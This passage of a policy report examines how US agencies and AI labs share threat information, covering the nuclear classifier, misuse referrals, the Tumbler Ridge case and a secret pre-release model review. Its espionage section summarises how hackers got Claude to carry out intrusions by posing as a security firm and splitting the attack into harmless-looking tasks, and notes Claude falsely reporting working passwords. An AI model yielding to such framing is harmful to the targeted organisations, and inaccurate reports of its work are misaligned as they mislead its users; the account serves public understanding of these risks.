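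The classifier may be useful even if Claude knows nothing secret. It examines the whole conversation, so it could detect someone trying to develop a weapon even when Claude's answers are worthless to them. A lab could then ban the account or decide whether to tell the authorities.

NNSA's test results would largely settle the argument, since they should show whether Claude ever told the experts something they did not want outsiders to know. While those results stay secret, Khlaaf cannot confirm her suspicion and Anthropic cannot publicly refute it. She is right that a good score on synthetic prompts does not show that Claude was ever dangerous. But her argument that the classifier is pointless depends on the assumption that danger comes only from secrets in the training data, and the Phillips case is evidence against that.

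### Other labs and other weapons

Anthropic offered its approach to the rest of the industry through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's other members included Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. No other lab appears to have announced doing so, although some may have nuclear filters they do not discuss publicly.

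Adopting it may be harder than the spokesperson suggested. Anthropic presented the project as a blueprint for working with NNSA, so a new lab would probably need the indicators and some of the agency's time to check its labels. CSET has proposed using the Frontier Model Forum as a point of contact for national security agencies, which might let NNSA deal with several labs at once.

There is also no public sign that an agency has helped build an equivalent classifier for biological or cyber threats by supplying indicators and checking the results. Anthropic has its own safeguards in both areas. It deliberately set Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers to block some harmless and borderline requests because the model had become better at hacking. They wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

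Nuclear weapons may be the easiest case. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with a warhead, whereas defenders and attackers both need to find flaws in software. Anthropic lets any user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, because blocking that would stop programmers from fixing their own products. A list of warning signs that separates spies from nuclear engineers fairly well might be much worse at separating hackers from security staff. Biology is probably in between, since vaccine research and weapons research can use the same methods.

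Anthropic's cyber project with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory, gave defenders a faster way to rehearse attacks rather than a filter for detecting dangerous users. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers there used Claude to imitate attacks on a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant. They estimated that Claude reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of several weeks. The government contributed a test site that an AI lab would not have.

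The future of the nuclear project is unclear. In February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over the company's limits on military use (Associated Press, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Trump allowed six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

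Anthropic runs the classifier, so the order did not switch it off. But the indicators came from tests of models released in 2024, and NNSA would have to do more work to update them for later models. Neither party has publicly confirmed that the tests continued. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on chemical, biological and cyber evaluations but none on nuclear ones.

Some testing between Anthropic and the government continued despite the dispute. In June 2026, a US official confirmed that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Agencies could evidently still work with the company when they wanted its model badly enough.

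### Threat intelligence for "willing" companies

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, instructed the government more broadly to work with AI labs. Section 4(c) required the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, which "may include sharing threat intelligence". The White House also listed help with vetting staff, joint red-team exercises, research that companies cannot do alone, better security for data centres, and technical support like that given to defence contractors.

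Officials had to develop partnerships, but the word "may" made sharing intelligence optional. The section does not change the classification rules or speed up clearances. An agency that wanted to warn a lab's uncleared engineers would still need a tear line, an indicator list or something similar.

The partnerships' stated purpose is also narrower than it first appears, since they are meant to help secure America's most advanced AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks". Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which can be a cheap way to copy its abilities. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* interprets the clause as a response to Chinese labs that, according to the White House, had sent millions of queries to American models to distill them.

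A warning that hackers in a certain country are trying to steal model weights would fit section 4(c) well. A warning that a terrorist group is asking chatbots about a toxin fits less well. The memorandum defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, and asking a chatbot for dangerous advice threatens none of these. The section doesn't forbid agencies from sharing the second kind of warning or tell them to share it.

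The memorandum also affects companies that have fallen out with the government. Section 3(b) tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year, for reasons that include testing and "threat intelligence sharing", but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. A lab in Anthropic's position could therefore keep receiving warnings, but only if an agency head was willing to defend the exception to the president's advisers.

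The deadline for the partnerships passed on 3 October 2026, and by early December no partnership under section 4(c) had been publicly announced. Two days before the deadline, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was still urging deeper collaboration with industry to counter China (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). Two days after it, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps companies defend their networks, was absent from the government's latest AI security project. CSET had suggested expanding one of CISA's existing programmes to share cyber intelligence with AI labs.

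The officials may nevertheless have met the deadline in private, since section 4(c) does not require them to announce a partnership or name the companies involved. The NSA's deputy director did not name the companies taking part in voluntary model testing when he spoke about the agency's role in it in August, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

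## How labs report misuse to governments

An AI lab may see a would-be attacker's questions before any government agency has heard of that person. In the United States, the lab nearly always decides for itself whether to tell the government. For example, a member of the hypothetical toxin group might open a chatbot account and ask what could replace the piece of laboratory equipment the group cannot buy.

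### From a flag to a ban

Software scans the question first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among the company's scanning tools. A question about laboratory equipment resembles thousands of others from chemists, so the software may well not flag it, and then nobody at the lab will read it. The lab could lower the threshold for flagging, but its staff would have to read more innocent people's conversations.

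If the software does flag the account, trained reviewers read the conversation in context and look at the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate the case for closer investigation. Threat intelligence would be most useful at this point. A reviewer who knew that a group was looking for substitute equipment would take the question seriously, but without that warning they would probably assume the user was a chemist on a small budget.

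When OpenAI finds a serious enough offence, it aims to revoke the user's access immediately, ban their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. The ban cuts off the model's help, but it also alerts the user and prevents the lab from seeing what they ask next. An agency might have preferred to leave the account open for a week to learn who else was involved.

OpenAI keeps most enforcement, including bans for violence, between itself and the user. In a limited number of cases, its staff assess the risk against set criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the hard ones. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

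Between July and September 2026, OpenAI alerted law enforcement agencies to users more than 200 times, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). ChatGPT has at least 800 million weekly users, so this is roughly one referral for every four million users. OpenAI did not give a figure for any earlier quarter, list the countries involved or say how many referrals led to arrests. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing those details. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* describes the criteria, volumes and error rates of such referrals as almost entirely hidden from the public.

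The police may also receive only part of a conversation. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested on suspicion of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's questions but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or treated the exchange as fiction.

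### What a lab cannot see

A lab knows most users by an email address, perhaps a phone number or payment card, and the internet address they connect from. Users can disguise all of these. If they reach the model through another company's app, the lab may know only which company it is. The lab also cannot see what users do offline, so it cannot tell whether someone asking about equipment has a laboratory or is writing a novel.

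The toxin group could split its questions among several labs, so that each lab saw only a few harmless-looking ones. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share some information about threats, but they would first have to recognise that the separate accounts were connected.

Downloadable models are even harder to monitor, because people can run them on their own computers without sending the developer any logs. Google reported in November 2025 that Russian military hackers had used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The malware got its commands from Qwen, a downloadable Chinese model, through the hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic could not have detected these requests, which did not go through their systems. If the hackers had run Qwen on their own machines, Hugging Face could not have detected them either.

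### Whom to tell

Police are a suitable contact when a particular person threatens others, since officers can visit a home and seize weapons. But the lab has to work out which force to call, which can be difficult if the user is abroad. In the Brazilian case, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

For hacking, a cyber agency such as CISA in the United States or the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain is more useful, because it can warn the intended victims and share technical details with other defenders. Software flaws that AI models discover have a separate clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE. An intelligence agency is the most likely to recognise the toxin group but the least likely to tell the lab what it found. Reporting to one also raises the most concern about surveillance.

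A lab can also publish what it knows. A public report is available to every other lab and potential victim at once, but attackers can read it too, so the lab has to leave things out.

### The emergency exception

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store electronic communications for the public from disclosing the contents. Under an emergency exception, a company may give messages to the government if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the emergency requires disclosure without delay. The exception does not require the company to disclose anything.

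OpenAI set its own test of "imminent" harm. The law used to require an "immediate" danger before a company could voluntarily disclose a customer's account records, but Congress replaced that wording in 2006, according to the amendment notes reproduced by PolicyRisk. The current wording still limits what a lab can send. A question about a substitute for laboratory equipment is hardly an emergency by itself, so a lab that forwarded the whole conversation on a hunch could break the law.

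Another exception allows a company to disclose messages where this is necessary to protect its own rights or property, which could cover an attack on the lab itself. A company must report any child sexual abuse material it finds to a national clearinghouse, but federal law imposes no similar duty to report a user who seems to be planning a shooting. Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, expects more litigation about the responsibility to report, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026).

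Courts might also decide that the Act does not cover chatbots. Congress wrote it with email and rented computing in mind, and a chatbot user is not writing to another person. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act covers both prompts and replies. She notes that courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications for more than twenty years. A federal agent also cited the Act when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT records, though Pfefferkorn concedes that he may have reused a template. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel of specialists who agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots but thought a court might rule otherwise because its definitions are outdated.

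If a court ruled that way, labs could more freely volunteer conversations to governments, subject to their privacy promises and other laws. Users would lose the Act's protection against official demands and would have to rely on the Constitution. Perkins Coie called the Constitution's application to chatbot conversations an open question.

For now, OpenAI behaves much as if the Act applies. Its policy on government requests requires a warrant or its equivalent to disclose the contents of conversations, except in emergencies (OpenAI, 2025). Police who want to read the rest of an account after a referral will therefore usually need a judge's approval. OpenAI also tells users before it hands over their data, unless the law forbids this or notice would be dangerous. Officials can ask it to preserve records for 90 days and then for another 90. Without such a request, it may delete the records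 before officials can obtain them.

### The 2015 cyber law

Spying on a company's network seldom puts anyone in danger of death, so the emergency exception rarely applies to hacking. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers some of these cases by letting companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government, even where other laws would forbid it. Indicators are the technical details that defenders need to recognise an attack, such as a malicious internet address or a method of getting past a security control. Before sharing them, companies must remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat.

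The cyber information-sharing law protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). It also shields what they submit from public-records requests. Sharing is voluntary, and the law would not help a lab report the toxin group, because the group's plans don't involve computer security.

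It also required intelligence and security officials to write procedures for sharing government information with companies, with classified indicators going to companies with cleared staff and declassified ones to others.

The law expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November, at the end of a government shutdown, then let it lapse again for a few days in early 2026. In late November 2026, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave 11 December 2026 as the next expiry date. A short-term funding bill set that date, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

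Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that business groups want Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the law in the annual defence bill. A long extension has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

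Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Those organisations could include AI labs, which have less experience of such exchanges than security companies. Daniel also wants Congress to add definitions for AI threats such as distillation attacks, although he thinks the current wording could cover much of what labs need to share.

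### Laws that require incident reports

California, New York and the European Union have gone further and require AI developers to report some incidents.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
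| The EU's AI Act, with deadlines from its code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" involving the models trained with the most computing power. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries or deaths caused by the theft of a model's weights or by loss of control over a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

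New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to the Californian law. The main difference for reporting is that New York's deadline is shorter.

The EU requires developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its voluntary code of practice gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the reporting duty since August 2026.

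All three laws leave out most of what a government would want to know about dangerous users. The toxin group's question would not trigger any of them, because nobody has yet come to harm. A failed attempt to build a weapon might not either. California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information from a model if it is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

The reports also go to bodies that may not know what to do with a foreign intelligence lead. California's emergency office may pass them to the federal government but does not have to. The public will see only annual summaries without names, starting from January 2027.

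### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then an educational assistant and five children at a school, according to the police account in Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The article reports that the attacker then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

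O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. Software had flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered a ban and a referral. They banned the account but did not refer it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return also missed a second account, which the company found only after the attacker's name became public.

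After the attack, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police said officers had visited the family home several times over concerns about mental health and had once seized guns there, which they later returned to their owner. A reviewer at OpenAI could not have known this. An officer who received the flagged conversations could have considered them alongside this history, though nobody can say whether that would have prevented the attack.

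O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it found it under its current rules, which allow a referral even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. The company had begun revising the rules with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests it started before the shooting. If so, it either did not recheck the accounts it had already banned or rechecked them and missed this one. Global News asked exactly when the rules had changed and got no answer.

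OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police and to improve its detection of returning users. On 4 March Solomon met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and asked him to apply the new standards to old cases. Solomon says Altman confirmed that this was under way, according to Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm it. In October the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that OpenAI might pause the accounts of users who kept returning to the subject, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*.

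The courts may decide whether the original decision was an honest misjudgment. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026, alleging that safety staff had recommended calling the police and that senior leaders had overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that other lawsuits blame the company's global affairs team. OpenAI denies those claims.

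*Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a new allegation from a November media report that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories. If the allegation is true, OpenAI's records contained stronger warning signs than the letter to Solomon described, though some of them may have been in the second account.

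The case has pushed OpenAI towards reporting more. That will probably catch some people who mean to act but also lead to more police visits to people who do not. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new, lower threshold is better than the old one without figures on how many referrals turn out to be groundless.

### The espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic handled a spying operation differently. In mid-September 2025 it noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, and spent about ten days working out the scale. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to try to break into the networks of roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attempts succeeded.

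The hackers had told Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each break-in. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work.

Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. On 13 November it published a report that described the method in detail but included no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the hackers had used or digital fingerprints of their files. Security researchers complained that without them they could not check the story or search their own networks for the same intruders. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, thought existing defences would probably catch the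 hackers' tools anyway, since many were ordinary open-source programs.

Beaumont's point partly excuses Anthropic, because indicators for common tools would have helped defenders less. But the addresses of the hackers' servers could still have been useful to a company that was not among the thirty known targets but suspected it had been attacked too. Anthropic may have given the addresses to the authorities in private. Its report did not name the agencies the company told or list what it gave them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the government got a fuller account than the public did.

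The 2015 cyber law was not in effect for six of the roughly eight weeks between discovery and publication. There is no public sign that this delayed Anthropic, but any indicators it shared during those six weeks may have lacked the usual protection from lawsuits.

### Newer reports, and what comes back

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. This time it said it had shared technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. The same month, Google's threat intelligence group reported on malware that used Google's Gemini model to write part of its own code, and published indicators for defenders to use. Google has an advantage here because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins and sees what hackers do on victims'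 networks.

OpenAI has focused on propaganda in its recent reports. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of accounts from Russia that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel. Investigators started with social media posts and found a website with copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

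Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI banned Russian accounts behind a fake think tank in Latin America and rated the campaign Category 5, the highest rating of any campaign it has disrupted. On OpenAI's six-step scale for influence campaigns, Category 5 means that celebrities, politicians or other prominent people spread the message.

Agencies have disclosed very little of what they send back to labs. The clearest example is the nuclear indicators that NNSA gave Anthropic, which came from a testing project rather than in response to a misuse report. Other companies have sometimes supplied leads instead. When OpenAI banned accounts behind an Iranian influence campaign in August 2024, it credited information that Microsoft had published a week earlier.

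Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was also issuing fewer general alerts than before, which he attributed to staff and budget cuts.

Labs may get more feedback in private, but OpenAI's public evidence for its police referrals doesn't suggest that it gets much. To support its statement that the referrals were disrupting violent plots, OpenAI linked to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in Florida. A lab that learns the outcomes of its referrals from the news will hear about arrests but seldom about false alarms, which it needs to know about to set its referral threshold properly.

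## Classified tests and unpublished rules for new models

Labs write misuse reports after someone has tried to use a model for harm. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives officials a way to examine a model before its release. The government has kept both the test and the rules for participating secret, although the order calls for secrecy only about the test.

### How the order works

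The White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to set up the process, which should run as follows:

1. The three agencies develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
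3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model next.
5. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

Under the order, the 30-day review comes before the developer releases a model to trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long partners can have the model before the public does, so a model might reach the public much more than a month after the government first gets it.

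With early access, a power company can find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals have the same tool. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that agencies should help get such tools, but it contains no rule for choosing between two hospitals that both want one.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help the hypothetical toxin group with its chemistry but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the order's definition. The order also gives developers no way to appeal the NSA director's decision and creates no rights they could enforce in court. It disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

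### A rulebook for selected companies

A separate document, the voluntary framework, contains the terms for taking part. It should cover matters such as confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection of the developer's intellectual property while officials have the model. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and a White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete by the deadline.

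Officials went through it with industry the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with some smaller companies. A person familiar with the meeting said only a handful of companies were in the room for the discussion of the framework itself, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

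The White House did not publish the framework. A White House official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. With that remark, the official claimed a right to withhold the framework but gave no reason for doing so. Forlini could not tell whether officials were protecting national security or did not want comments from outside experts.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two conditions. The order has a single measured threshold, which is for hacking. The two definitions would be consistent if the classified benchmark determines what counts as a risk. If it does not, officials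 may be able to call in a model for other reasons, such as its knowledge of biology.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are almost ready for release. The government would then test something close to what the public will use, but a developer that learns of a serious problem at that stage can fix it only by delaying the launch. The model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it.

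Axios also reported that employees would have limited access to the model during the review. Nolan takes these employees to be the lab's own staff. If so, the rule would address the risks of a lab using an unreleased model internally, which many earlier proposals left out. But the order calls for protection against "insider risk" while the government has access, so the limit might apply to officials instead.

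### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four federal bodies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records unless an exemption applies. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on 1 September.

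Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) infers that the framework is unclassified, because the order applies the word "classified" to the benchmark and not to the framework, and because officials had shown the framework to private companies and described it as unclassified. It also argues that a late release would be of little use, since new models were already going through the review under rules that nobody outside could examine.

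The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By mid-month the government had sent 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

On 30 October the government told the group that it was withholding in full the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index the government supplied. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records are emails to AI labs, and one letter, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The earliest is dated 25 June, so officials were approving partners about five weeks before the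 framework was finished.

The last record is a 24 May draft of the executive order on AI security that Trump signed nine days later. The government cited it as the record covering its legal authority, so outsiders can see that government lawyers discussed the question but not what they concluded.

| | Secrecy in the order | Government's stated reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Classified | None in the order |
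| Threshold | Apparently classified | None in the order |
| Framework | None | National security, the 2015 cyber information-sharing law, and privileged advice |
| Names of trusted partners | None | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential customer lists |

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so the government now seems to be treating at least part of the framework as classified, though its official implied in August that it was not. One passage may quote the secret threshold, but the government says it cannot separate out even a few releasable lines. Officials may also have classified the document after the group requested it, which the 2009 classification order allows if an agency's senior officials direct it.

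The 2015 cyber law looks like a better reason for withholding the partners' names than for withholding the framework. The law protects information that companies submit to the government. The names come from customer lists that labs submitted, while the framework is the government's own document. By early December, there was no public sign that a court had ruled on any of these exemptions, and the framework was still unpublished.

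### Is the review voluntary?

Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that the president could not have created a compulsory licence by this order alone. He would have needed a new statute from Congress or an existing one, which the order does not invoke. The disclaimer about licensing may therefore reflect the limits of his power as much as a preference for cooperation.

Critics on the left and right think labs have little choice in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described it to Nolan as "de facto licensing" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's policy.

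Their main evidence comes from June. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two models offline. Semafor reported that later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users. OpenAI agreed, though no public order required it to. After what happened to Anthropic, a lab would probably hesitate to refuse a request for 30 days' access.

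But both events came before the framework, so neither shows what happens to a lab that declines to join it. No lab is publicly known to have declined. Officials could also have used the government's power over exports against a reluctant lab without the framework.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. If officials delayed such a company's next model under secret criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the reason was security or retaliation.

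### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had been doing similar work more openly. On 5 May 2026 the department announced new voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then the centre had completed at least 40 assessments and published some, including one of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May.

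The White House was already weakening the centre. In April it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the department took down its announcement of the new agreements. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the centre had been instructed to remove it while the White House worked out the executive order (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026). The order gave CAISI no role, though officials must consult the head of NIST, CAISI's parent body. Asked about this, a White House spokesperson said that "numerous agencies" were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

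On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The instruction is not public. But a November Associated Press article, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The order's deadline had passed three months earlier, so the pause has lasted longer than its reported purpose required.

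The PBS News version of the same article, *AP sources* (2026), adds that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This raised concerns about their independence, because the centre is formally part of the Commerce Department.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), he argued that open findings help later researchers and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with the centre.

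Budd's position is hard to fault on security grounds, because CAISI's work on biological and chemical risks is unrelated to the classified benchmark. Halting all of CAISI's reports deprives the public of results that the order did not make secret.

### Small companies and open models

Axios reported that many companies with less advanced models seem likely to remain outside the framework. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, also seem likely to remain outside it. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts an open model after its release.

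One advantage of being left out is that open-model developers don't have to delay a launch for a month. But such companies told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Some fear that customers will start to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. A bank's lawyers might well prefer a model that the NSA has examined, even if the NSA only tested how dangerous it was.

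The exclusion also covers the models that worry Washington most. Advanced open models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not far behind the American leaders. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said of two of them in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials could download and test an open model, but they could not give trusted partners a head start because attackers would already have it. If a Chinese company releases a comparable model during an American lab's review, the partners lose much of their advantage.

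Open models could still come under the framework later, according to people who spoke to The Daily Signal for *SCOOP* (2026). An American developer would then need a review before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards, but a Chinese developer would have little reason to volunteer for one.

Allied governments also don't know how the framework applies to them. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any of them could become a trusted partner. Two months later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

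### The NSA as examiner and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. This slightly overstates the director's power, because the Treasury and CISA build the benchmark with the NSA. But all three are government agencies, and none has to show the benchmark to an outsider.

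Any benchmark is likely to contain mistakes. Researchers regularly find wrong answers and broken tasks in public ones, usually because other people have tried to use them. If a fault in the NSA's test made a dangerous model look harmless, the model's developer would have no reason to complain, and nobody else would know.

The federation proposes that the Pentagon bring in research centres that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities, and because their outside work is limited, they do not depend on money from AI labs. Government officials would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money. The centres would also be less independent of the NSA than of the labs, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and works with some of the centres. Even so, having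 a second team able to check the test would be an improvement, and it would not require publishing any secrets.

The federation wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualified, and a company that officials rejected could ask why.

On 9 September a broader coalition, made up of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework itself. Gold (2026) noted in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. The coalition argued that rules known only to the largest labs could entrench those labs, and that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own. It accepted that officials might have good reasons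 to withhold some parts.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that did not sign the letter, made the more practical complaint that a hidden evaluation does not help people who need to know, when a model causes trouble, whether the fault lies in the model or in how a company has set it up.

### What secrecy protects

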